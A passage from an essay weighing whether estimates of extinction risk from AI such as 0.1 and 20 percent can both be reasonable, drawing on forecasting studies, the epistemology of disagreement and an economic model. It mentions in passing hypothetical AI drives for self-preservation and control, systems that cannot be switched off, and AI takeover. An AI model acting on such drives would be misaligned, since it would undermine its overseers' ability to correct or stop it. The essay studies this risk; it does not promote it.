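Correcting the tournament superforecasters' timing alone would raise their estimate of extinction risk only to about 1 percent, as their own answers assuming general AI by 2070 showed. Correcting the 2023 sceptics' chance of powerful AI by 2100 would raise their estimate even less, because they already put that chance at 90 percent. Their date of 2450 is more open to doubt. If they misjudged the later stages of AI's rise as badly as the superforecasters misjudged the early ones, the dangers they expected after 2100 might come well before then, and they would have to move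 some of the probability of those dangers into this century.

When the institute compared superforecasters with experts, it found no link between short-run forecasting accuracy and estimates of the long-run risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, even though the experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was eight times as high. The experts did better on questions about AI, which is some reason to trust their estimates more, but someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still misjudge the risk of extinction.

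We also know little about how well skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues note that questions in the main study of superforecasters stayed open for 214 days on average. They also mention research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, who found that experts could beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of political question over 25 years, though their forecasts were much less accurate over that period than over two years.

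### Do the least worried know the least?

The 2023 sceptics had 80 hours to learn the arguments, and most people who dismiss the risk have had far less time. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find out how much they knew about the subject. Most worked at universities, some in industry, and fewer than a dozen were safety researchers.

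Field asked people who build or study AI how well they knew several terms from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any long-term goal would give an AI reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21 percent knew the term at least fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The idea is central to the case that AI could be dangerous, so many experts evidently form opinions about the risk without having read much about it.

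Respondents who knew the term were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. But the correlation was only −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so knowing how familiar someone is with the term would barely help us guess their opinion. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 57 in every 100 people with above-average knowledge would be more worried than average.

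Field found a bigger difference on whether people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that they can, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only about a quarter of the sample knew the term well, so the 15 percent amounts to around four people.

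The pattern also has several possible explanations. Ignorance might make people complacent, as Field suggests. Or worry might lead people to read more about safety, while people who find the first few arguments unconvincing stop reading. The safety researchers may account for part of the correlation, since they know the vocabulary from their work and most of them chose that work because they took the risk seriously. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety.

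A small experiment within the survey bears on the first explanation. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The warnings produced no clear change in opinion. Only 87 people completed that part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing the literature. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that hearing the argument is enough to persuade sceptics.

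People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most respondents hardly knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Presumably some of them had worked out the idea for themselves. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same survey to claim, with no better justification, that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works.

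The survey has two further limits. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about nine in ten did not reply. Those who did may have been unusually interested in safety or unusually irritated by it. Field also reports agreement with statements but no probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent might well say that people overstate it, and so might someone who puts it at 0.001 percent. We therefore can't use the results to determine whether people with estimates near 0.1 percent know less than those with estimates near 5 percent.

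### Biases on both sides

Few people would spend their careers studying extinction from AI if they thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, so a survey of specialists in the subject will find high estimates even if the evidence doesn't support them. The selection works in reverse among people who build AI for other reasons, since anyone who came to think the work might kill everyone would have a motive to leave. Some people who think this stay and say so publicly, as Hubinger has at Anthropic.

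A reader of the institute's summary thought that worried people also have more to lose by changing their minds. If they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could move from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent without much embarrassment. This argument has some merit, but sceptics have interests too. Employees and shareholders of AI companies can make a lot of money if the technology goes ahead, and a superforecaster's standing depends on a reputation for not getting carried away.

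Social pressure can then strengthen whatever view a group already holds. In the 2022 tournament, the people most convinced of the danger from AI expected other participants' long-run estimates to be higher than they were. Someone whose friends all say 20 percent may come to think of that as moderate, and superforecasters who mostly talk to one another can just as easily come to think of 1 percent as alarmist. The 2023 sceptics cared more about superforecasters changing their minds than about any other evidence the institute asked about.

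Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which favours low estimates of risk. This assumption serves forecasters well on short questions. Suppose a great upheaval has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. On a question that stays open for 214 days, its chance is about 0.6 percent, so a forecaster who treats it as impossible will almost always be right. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, its chance is about 54 percent. Forecasters who succeed on short questions for years could therefore learn a rule that fails badly over a century. Superforecasters know this in principle, and the 2023 group did expect large changes after 2100, but their extremely late dates suggest that the habit may still have influenced them.

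People worried about AI are more susceptible to vivid disaster stories, and those in the 2023 study were more willing than the sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Such arguments can be sound, but long chains of reasoning about the future have often failed, and the people who build them may not notice which step is weak.

As Alex pointed out, nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, but a high estimate is almost as hard to refute as a low one. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20 percent still gives humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving. If humanity survives to 2100, Bayes' rule will shift the odds between the 20 percent forecaster and one who says 0.1 percent by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.25, in favour of the lower estimate.

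Questions with nearer dates can do more to show whether the sceptics or the worried group understand AI better. The sceptics gave a 1 percent chance that METR or a similar body would find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and the worried group gave 25 percent. A positive finding would favour the worried group's view of AI by 25 to 1, while a negative one would favour the sceptics' view by about 1.3 to 1. Either result would test their understanding only up to 2030, and a group that did well could still misjudge the rest of the century.

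### From a group to a person

Suppose most people who say 0.1 percent are ignorant or biased. If we know nothing else about someone who gives that figure, we should suspect that she has reasoned badly. But we can usually find out more about her, and what we learn can quickly outweigh what we know about the group.

Suppose 100 people say 0.1 percent, and 20 of them have thought carefully. We ask each person to explain the case for concern in a way that worried people would accept as fair, and 18 of the 20 careful people and 8 of the 80 careless ones can do it. A randomly chosen member of the group has a 20 percent chance of being careful, but someone who passes the test has a chance of 18 in 26, or about 69 percent.

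The same goes for motives. One forecaster may have given a low figure because she likes to seem level-headed, and another a high one because he wants his work to matter. If either can also give good reasons, the motive doesn't make those reasons any worse, though it does justify checking them more carefully.

To show that a particular forecaster has reasoned badly, a critic therefore has to find the mistake in her beliefs. Sometimes this is easy. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.1 percent but also sees a 20 percent chance that new evidence will have justifiably raised her estimate to at least 1 percent by 2030. Those two beliefs contradict each other, because a 20 percent chance of reaching 1 percent means her estimate should be at least 0.2 percent today. Rosenberg and colleagues checked their participants' forecasts for inconsistencies and discarded 13, or about 2 percent.

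## Can two people reason soundly from the same evidence and reach 0.1 and 20 percent?

Consistency is the weakest standard philosophers apply to beliefs, and a forecaster who says 0.1 percent can meet it as easily as one who says 20 percent. Most philosophers also ask whether an estimate fits the evidence, whether it comes from a reliable method, and whether the forecaster would revise it after learning something new.

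### What counts as sound reasoning

Kelly notes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that orthodox Bayesians accept any starting credences that obey the laws of probability. A forecaster breaks those laws if she puts extinction at 0.1 percent overall, but gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. The last two figures already multiply to 0.5 percent. She can fix this by changing any of the three numbers, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one she should change.

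Most people who call 0.1 percent unsound mean that it doesn't fit the evidence. That can be true even if the person's probabilities are consistent with one another. It is also hard to prove, because there is no agreed way to measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction of extinction.

A belief can also fit the evidence without being held because of it. Suppose the case against a defendant is weak and two jurors vote to acquit. One weighed the testimony, while the other ignored it and voted to acquit because of the defendant's looks. The evidence supports both votes, but only the first juror reasoned well. Similarly, a forecaster may know every good argument for a low risk and still say 0.1 percent mainly because her colleagues would laugh at 5 percent. We can test this by asking whether she would change her estimate if someone refuted the argument she cites. If she wouldn't,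 her estimate doesn't depend on that argument.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. For credences, the natural equivalent is calibration. Whether a superforecaster's estimate is justified then depends on how we describe her method. "Careful forecasting" has an excellent record over a few years, "predicting the progress of AI" has a poor one, and "estimating the chance of human extinction" has no record.

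People also can't show that a method is reliable by using only that method. Someone who looks at a hundred walls, sees that each is red, and counts a hundred successes for her eyesight has learned nothing about how well she sees. Superforecasters and worried researchers do something similar when they are reassured by agreement within their own group.

It is easier to check whether someone is ready to revise their estimate. Someone can hold a credence of 0.1 percent and be ready to revise it, but not a credence of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise it. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did well on this test, since they named a finding that would raise their estimate tenfold.

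A very low estimate can be consistent and open to revision, and nobody yet knows how reliable the methods behind it are. The remaining question is whether it fits the evidence, and whether an estimate of 20 percent could fit the same evidence.

### One rational credence, or several?

Some philosophers think any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. They call this the uniqueness thesis, and Roger White made the best-known case for it in 2005. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can sometimes allow more than one rational credence.

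Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism partly with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to conclude that everyone on one side must be irrational. Uniqueness is also implausibly precise. If you see one black raven after another, it implies an exact number at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that being rational could enable anyone to find that number.

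Goldman observed that people who disagree rarely have all the same evidence, so such examples might not refute uniqueness. This is partly true of AI, since some of the most informative data on the pace of research is inside the companies. But Schoenfield replies that palaeontologists read the same books and papers, and that differences in personal experience, such as their childhoods or where they buy groceries, can't explain a dispute about dinosaurs. Similarly, the participants in the 2023 project exchanged arguments for eight weeks and still ended up at 0.12 and 20 percent.

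Suppose a critic accepts uniqueness and thinks the evidence supports 20 percent. She must call 0.1 percent unsound, but also 15 and 25 percent. Since nearly everyone's estimate is then unsound, her objection to 0.1 percent has to be that it is much further off than most. In odds, she would consider 0.1 percent about 250 times too low and 5 percent less than five times too low. She also has to show that the evidence supports something near 20 percent. Believing that one right answer exists doesn't help her find it, and a sceptic who accepts uniqueness can call her estimate unsound too.

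A critic who accepts permissivism has to show that 0.1 percent lies outside the permitted range. Sceptics can't rebut her just by pointing out that reasonable people disagree, because permissivism requires only that *some* evidence allows more than one credence. In Kelly's example, one person is at 70 percent and another is slightly lower, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.1 and 20 percent. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* objects that permissivists have concentrated on finding counterexamples to uniqueness and still have to explain how far the permission extends.

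Two people could reach 0.1 and 20 percent from the same evidence if they started with different priors. Schoenfield holds that people can rationally differ because they have different epistemic standards, meaning different ways of weighing evidence. For a Bayesian, these include the prior. Suppose two forecasters agree that the evidence is 3.5 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. One starts at 6.7 percent, Freitas-Groff's average for species displaced by more capable ones, and ends at 20 percent. The other starts at about 0.03 percent, between his figure for alleged extinction threats and his figure for inventions, and ends at 0.1 percent. Both conclusions are reasonable if both starting points are.

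White argues against this by imagining two pills, one that would make you believe a claim and one that would make you disbelieve it. If the evidence permits either attitude, taking a pill at random seems as good as studying the evidence. Schoenfield answers that you already have standards for judging evidence, and that having them includes thinking they are a better guide to the truth than the alternatives. A random pill might leave you with a belief that your standards count against, or replace them with standards you don't now trust. You can't defend your standards without relying on them, but neither can someone who thinks the evidence permits only one attitude.

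Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this appeal to standards fails to remove the arbitrariness. The worry is serious for AI because many forecasters don't have firm standards about reference classes. Permissivism can protect a forecaster only if she finds her starting point better than the alternatives, and being used to it isn't enough. Suppose the sceptic, on reflection, considers 6.7 percent just as good a guide to the truth as her own 0.03 percent. Her standards then give her no reason to prefer her own number. If she gives each starting point half her confidence, her prior becomes about 3.4 percent, and the same evidence raises it to 11 percent.

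People often pick up a standard of reasoning from the company they keep. Schoenfield discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that he accepted a distinction about meaning because he had studied at Oxford, and would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. Standards absorbed in childhood shape everything a person later thinks, so they probably fit the rest of her beliefs. Beliefs picked up at graduate school may clash with standards she already had, so she has some reason to doubt that she holds them rationally. Most people form their views on superintelligence as adults, often among friends or colleagues who share them. A forecaster who realises that she would say 20 percent if she had joined a different circle needn't drop her estimate, but she should check it against how she reasons about other dangers.

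### When an equal disagrees

When the two forecasters meet, each learns that someone intelligent and well informed reached a very different number, which is new evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that people don't always respond to their evidence in the best way, so being rational includes allowing for one's own mistakes. A peer's disagreement is a sign of such a mistake. Christensen concludes that competent inquirers who disagree must often be much less confident than they would otherwise be.

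Adam Elga goes further and holds that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. He imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You consider yourselves equally good at it, and nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70 percent confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because you have learned nothing about who won any of the races, so you cannot be entitled to the 70 percent confidence that led to it.

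Kelly thinks this gives too little weight to the original evidence. In his main example, two peers put the probability of a hypothesis at 80 and 20 percent. The evidence supports 20 percent, and the second peer says 20 because she recognizes this. Giving their opinions equal weight would move both peers to 50 percent, as if neither had any evidence except the other's opinion. Kelly accepts that she should perhaps move a little, but finds it implausible that she should move as far as the peer who misread the evidence.

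He adds a case in which both people misjudge the evidence. It supports 30 percent, but one person says 70 and the other 90, and they agree to settle on 80. If equal weight is correct, 80 percent is then the reasonable credence for them, although neither has given the other a good reason for it. Two superforecasters who both underestimated AI could reassure each other in this way, and so could two researchers who both overestimated the risk because of stories about rogue machines.

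Kelly's criticism is convincing as an account of who has reasoned well, but it gives the forecasters little guidance. The sceptic and the worried expert each believe they read the evidence correctly, and one of them must be wrong if only one reading is rational. They can follow the equal weight view without knowing which of them that is. But able philosophers reject that view, and by its own standard their disagreement should make its supporters less confident in it. Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 AM about being a bit more confident in moving towards one's peers than the view allows.

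This debate overlaps with the one about uniqueness. If only one credence is rational, a peer's disagreement is evidence that you made a mistake. If the evidence permits both 0.1 and 20 percent, the disagreement may show only that the other person has different standards. Schoenfield therefore thinks that learning of a disagreement should greatly lower your confidence only when it gives you reason to suspect that your belief is irrational. However, *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* argues that in many philosophical disputes, permissivism doesn't let the two sides keep their views while respecting each other's reasoning.

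### Who may deny that the other side are equals?

A sceptic doesn't have to move her estimate toward the worried experts' if she has good reason to think they are less likely to be right than she is. But she can't use their conclusion as that reason. Under Christensen's Independence principle, as set out in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, she must judge their credentials without relying on the reasoning behind her own belief. Otherwise any amateur could dismiss any number of experts because they had all reached what he thinks is the wrong answer.

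Both people have some independent grounds for favouring their own estimate, though neither has an overwhelming advantage. The sceptic can point to the superforecasters' record of calibration, and the worried expert can point out that the superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress.

An answer can be so absurd that it is evidence of a mistake. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280, the first can be confident that the second made a mistake. Elga allows this because the first friend would have expected, before doing the sum, that an absurd-looking answer would be wrong. A sceptic may find 20 percent absurd in the same way, but many worried experts find 0.1 percent just as absurd, so the apparent absurdity of the other side's answer doesn't favour either side.

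Elga also argues that people in deep disputes seldom count their opponents as peers. Someone who opposes abortion usually also disagrees with its defenders about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. If she sets all of those views aside, she has too little left to judge how reliable her opponents are. Something similar may be true of a person who thinks superintelligence is an incoherent idea and one who expects it in three years. The argument applies less well to the 2023 participants, because both groups expected powerful AI this century and could state each other's arguments. That common ground makes it harder for either group to say it has no basis for treating the other as peers.

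### Combining the two numbers

Even people who agree to meet halfway have to decide where halfway is. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasters is:

combined odds = √(first person's odds × second person's odds)

A credence of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, and one in a million means odds of about 0.000001. The square root of their product is 0.0005, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 percent. Averaging the two probabilities gives 10 percent, 200 times as much.

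| Worried expert | Sceptic | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% | One in a million | 10% | 0.05% |
| 20% | One in a billion | 10% | 0.0016% |
| 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Averaging makes sense if one of the two is working from the right picture of the world and you can't tell which. Suppose two engineers inspect a footbridge. One puts the chance that it will collapse under you at 20 percent, the other at one in a million. If each is equally likely to have understood the structure, your chance of falling is about 10 percent, whether the second engineer says one in a million or one in a billion. Under the geometric rule, the second engineer could lower the combined estimate as far as they liked by giving a smaller number. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero, and any one of them would have reduced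 a whole group's estimate to zero under this rule.

The geometric rule makes sense if both people have considered everything, including the chance that they are mistaken. The difference between one in a thousand and one in a million then reflects a difference in their evidence or judgement, which ordinary averaging discards.

The geometric rule also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates. Suppose the expert at 20 percent and the sceptic at one in a million learn something that is four times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The geometric rule gives 0.2 percent in either order, while averaging gives 25 percent if they update first and 31 percent if they combine first.

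The geometric rule has been slightly more accurate on past forecasts. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than either the average or the median. A later comparison on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus ranked the rules in the same order, though giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy about twice as much as changing the rule. The Metaculus comparison used only probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, so we can't use it to decide how to treat an answer of one in a million.

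Neither rule works when each person knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two people both start at 1 percent, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10 percent. Someone who knew both pieces should estimate about 55 percent.

In the dispute about AI, whether 0.1 percent is defensible depends greatly on which rule is used. Under averaging, a sceptic who gives 1 percent weight to the view that the risk is 10 percent reaches 0.1 percent even if she gives the other 99 percent to there being no risk. If the rival view is 20 percent, she can give it at most half a percent weight and stay at 0.1 percent. She would have to consider her own side at least 199 times as likely to be right, and nothing in the two sides' track records comes near to justifying that.

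Thorstad objects on Reflective Altruism to assigning weights of 1 percent without support. The objection is weaker here, because the weight is given to the judgement of people who have studied the subject for years. The sceptic needs a reason to think it is worth almost nothing.

The geometric rule raises her estimate much less than averaging does. Suppose her own reasoning gives 0.01 percent, and she gives the experts at 20 percent a weight of 29 percent. Applying the weights to the logarithms of the odds gives 0.1 percent, while averaging the probabilities with the same weights gives almost 6 percent. Her estimate of 0.1 percent may therefore already give considerable weight to the experts who disagree with her.

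The dispute over whether superintelligence would be a tool or a rival is like the one between the two engineers, which is a reason to average the two estimates. So anyone who defends 0.1 percent as a compromise with worried experts should be able to explain why the experts' 20 percent is a rough overall judgement rather than the result of a view of superintelligence that may be correct.

### Does the disagreement tell us anything about the risk?

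In reply to shminux's question about extreme probabilities in an immature field, one commenter argued that the field's opinions are irrelevant because a sound reasoner tries to track how the world is. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky, who thinks he could in principle notice that humanity was doomed, even though many people would deny it in every possible world, however doomed.

This is right about the mere fact that people disagree. If there would be sceptics whether or not AI was going to kill everyone, their existence isn't evidence either way. The same is true of people who predict extinction, since we would expect to find some even if AI were perfectly safe.

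But how many people join each side, and which people, can depend on how great the danger is, which is why Christiano's change of mind counted as evidence. If a forecaster has already examined the test results that alarmed the researchers, though, their alarm adds little beyond a check on whether she read the results correctly.

We can also judge forecasters by whether their estimates track the world. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a house without a fire may be working or may have no battery, and only smoke would show which. Similarly, if a sceptic would still have said 0.1 percent had the laboratories been reporting much worse results, her estimate provides no information about the risk, even if it is correct. The same is true of a worried expert who would say 20 percent however well the work on alignment was going.

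## Is the mistake to give a number at all, and what depends on the number?

Some critics think nobody's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is a reliable guide to the actual risk. On their view, 0.1 and 20 percent are equally unfounded, and a sceptic who rejects 20 percent for lack of evidence should reject her own 0.1 percent too.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most careful case that giving a number at all is the mistake. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as insurers do. But they think the events people have compared with AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a tested theory. Astronomers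 can work out how often large asteroids hit Earth from thousands of recorded small impacts, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

That leaves the forecaster's own track record, which isn't enough by itself. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her. Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to show that even a long record can hide a serious fault. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100 percent, this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely changes the score. The better forecaster would need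 around a hundred million forecasts to pull reliably ahead under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

This goes too far, because counting how many of the predicted events happen can reveal errors that an overall score can miss. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. By her figure, about five of them should happen. If none does, her figure was almost certainly too high, since the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent if it were correct. The same check needs about 5,000 events to tell 0.1 percent from one in a million. Such a record would still be little evidence of how well she can forecast the risk from superintelligence, for the same reason that skill at forecasting elections is little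 evidence of skill at forecasting about aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, because they think governments shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity, and they allow that it may help companies. Their argument is about what can justify a law, so a person could accept all of it and still put the risk at 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

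### The complaint in 2026

Similar objections became common after Hubinger's warning in September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that Hubinger's 10 percent "sounds scientific" and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. She also gave the deadline as 2030, though he was talking about the next decade. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced an interview with Pinker by asking where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

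Pinker's reported retort about "moods with decimal points" is harsher, but it conflicts with a comparison in his November essay. He observes there that Alexander's range of one in five to one in three makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, going by the odds on a betting market. If Alexander's figure were just a mood, nobody could say it was higher than the odds on Rubio.

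Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is little use when the event is human extinction. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help. Planners at a large mainframe maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power without thinking hard about what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast might not have warned them about laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone could know the exact risk of extinction without knowing which danger to prepare for.

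The Cosmos Institute argues that a probability is useful if observations can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the error. But a forecaster can move from 5 to 7.5 percent by swapping one story about how AI kills everyone for another, without contradicting any observation. The institute also cites the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where we can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't. It thinks p(doom) makes uncertainty look like risk.

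Part of this complaint applies to any single probability. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, neither rain nor sunshine proves her wrong. Observations can also bear on extinction estimates to some extent, since the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said in advance which findings would change their minds. But the Cosmos Institute is right that no tested model connects such findings to extinction. A sceptic who says that a certain result would raise her estimate tenfold is therefore relying on judgement for the size of the increase, as she did for the original estimate.

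The institute does reject one number, the investor Marc Andreessen's 0 percent, because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions nobody has tested. The same reasoning counts against one in a billion billion and, less strongly, against one in a million, so the figures can't all be equally unfounded.

### When "unknowable" turns into "very low"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained that Narayanan and Kapoor quietly treat an unknowable risk as a very low one. They discuss several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being drawn to the subject, but set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Byrnes asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform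 policy* raised the same question, and added that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

Their defence is that the burden of evidence falls on high estimates, because people use them to argue for restricting others' freedom. This is a reasonable rule for political argument, although companies that build dangerous systems also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. But the rule is not evidence about how likely extinction is. Anyone who concludes that the risk is low because nobody has proved it high commits Alexander's safe uncertainty fallacy.

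Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough number in mind. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15 percent as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times higher than they would comfortably call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold near 0.015 percent. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a normal technology, gives a reason to expect a low risk, and that reason is a view about AI that people can dispute.

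People who refuse to give a number still have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Alien invasions have no reference class or tested theory either, so governments must be relying on a rough judgement that one is unlikely. Suppose a government rejects a safety measure that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but would delay new medicines, causing a million deaths. If it believes those figures and wants to save as many lives as possible, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.125 percent. It might instead doubt that the measure works, so we can't infer its credence from its choice alone.

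The Cosmos Institute answers that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures, and decide in advance which observed harms will trigger stronger ones. This is good advice. Following it doesn't require a precise probability, but it does require a rough one, because nobody can decide whether a measure is cheap enough without some idea of how likely the danger is.

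### A range instead of a number

Someone who thinks 0.1 percent is falsely precise can instead give a range for the probability of extinction, such as 0.01 to 10 percent, without favouring any figure within it. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. The Cosmos Institute says that Bayesian probability demands precise credences, but some Bayesians, including the philosopher James Joyce, disagree.

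Joyce thinks a credence should be only as definite as the evidence behind it. If you know a coin is fair, you should be 50 percent confident of heads. If you know only that it may be biased, by any amount in either direction, saying 50 percent hides how much less you know. Joyce represents this state of mind as a committee whose members each have precise credences, and you believe whatever they all agree on. In the example about AI, the whole committee agrees that humanity will probably survive, but its members disagree about whether the risk is above 1 percent.

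A committee can learn from evidence because each member follows Bayes' rule. If the evidence is ten times as likely when AI will cause extinction as when it won't, the member at 0.01 percent moves to about 0.1 percent, and the member at 10 percent moves to about 53 percent. The range rises but becomes no more definite. It would narrow only if the members disagreed about how strong the evidence is.

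An imprecise credence is different from a precise one spread over several possibilities. Suppose the forecaster spreads her confidence evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that she thinks the best-supported figure is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 0.1 and 1 or between 1 and 10. She then has a single credence, the average, which is about 1.4 percent, while her median is 0.3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average, though the median may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by someone's true belief. Two people with the same doubts could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of more than four.

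The philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise credences lead to bad choices. His argument uses a pair of bets, which we can adapt to AI. Let the event be that AI kills at least a million people by 2040, and let the forecaster's credence in it run from 0.01 to 10 percent. Someone offers her these bets, one after the other:

| | If the disaster happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the disaster | She wins $99 | She loses $1 |
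| Bet against the disaster | She loses $98 | She wins $2 |
| Both bets | She wins $1 | She wins $1 |

The bet on the disaster looks bad at the bottom of her range and the bet against it looks bad at the top, so her credences seem to let her refuse both and give up a guaranteed dollar. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because anyone above 1 percent should bet on the disaster and anyone below 2 percent should bet against it.

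She could avoid the loss by accepting the second bet if she refused the first. Elga objects that refusing the first bet doesn't change what she stands to win or lose on the second, so it is hard to see why it should matter. A government could make the same mistake by refusing to pay for safety research because the risk may be tiny, while also refusing to let companies build useful systems because the risk may be large. Elga's argument is a good reason to consider such decisions together, but a weaker reason to think that the evidence about superintelligence supports one exact number.

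Some very low estimates may be the bottom of a range. We could check by asking the forecaster about 5 percent. If she says it is too high, 0.1 percent is her credence. If she says it might be just as reasonable as her own figure, her credence is a range, and she misleads people by reporting only the lowest part of it. She also can't use 0.1 percent to reject a measure that would be worthwhile if the risk were 5 percent. But it would be unfair to read every such estimate this way. The sceptics in the 2023 study, for example, knew their opponents' case well and still settled on a figure near 0.1 percent.

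### Eight million expected deaths

A 0.1 percent chance of losing about eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, or a little over 100,000 a year if spread over the years until 2100. That is enough to justify substantial funding, but it doesn't automatically make AI the world's most urgent problem, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

The figure also leaves out much of what someone with a very low estimate may fear. The 2023 sceptics gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people by 2100, which implies at least 48 million expected deaths. And extinction would prevent every future generation from existing. People disagree about how much that matters, but anyone who gives it weight has a stronger reason to act.

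Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, but the calculation above does not rely on infinite losses. They accept that a credible 1 percent risk of billions of deaths would justify far more spending and perhaps a halt to AI development, so they want to see a sound method behind the number first.

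### How much risk would a planner accept?

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner work out in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange. Without an AI takeover, the economy in their model grows by 1.75 percent a year. If AI takes over the important decisions, it either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30 percent a year forever. The planner is indifferent when

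acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without a takeover ÷ welfare after a safe takeover)

The result depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption *C* as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where *C* is a multiple of what people need to survive and θ measures aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing and there is no upper limit. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift.

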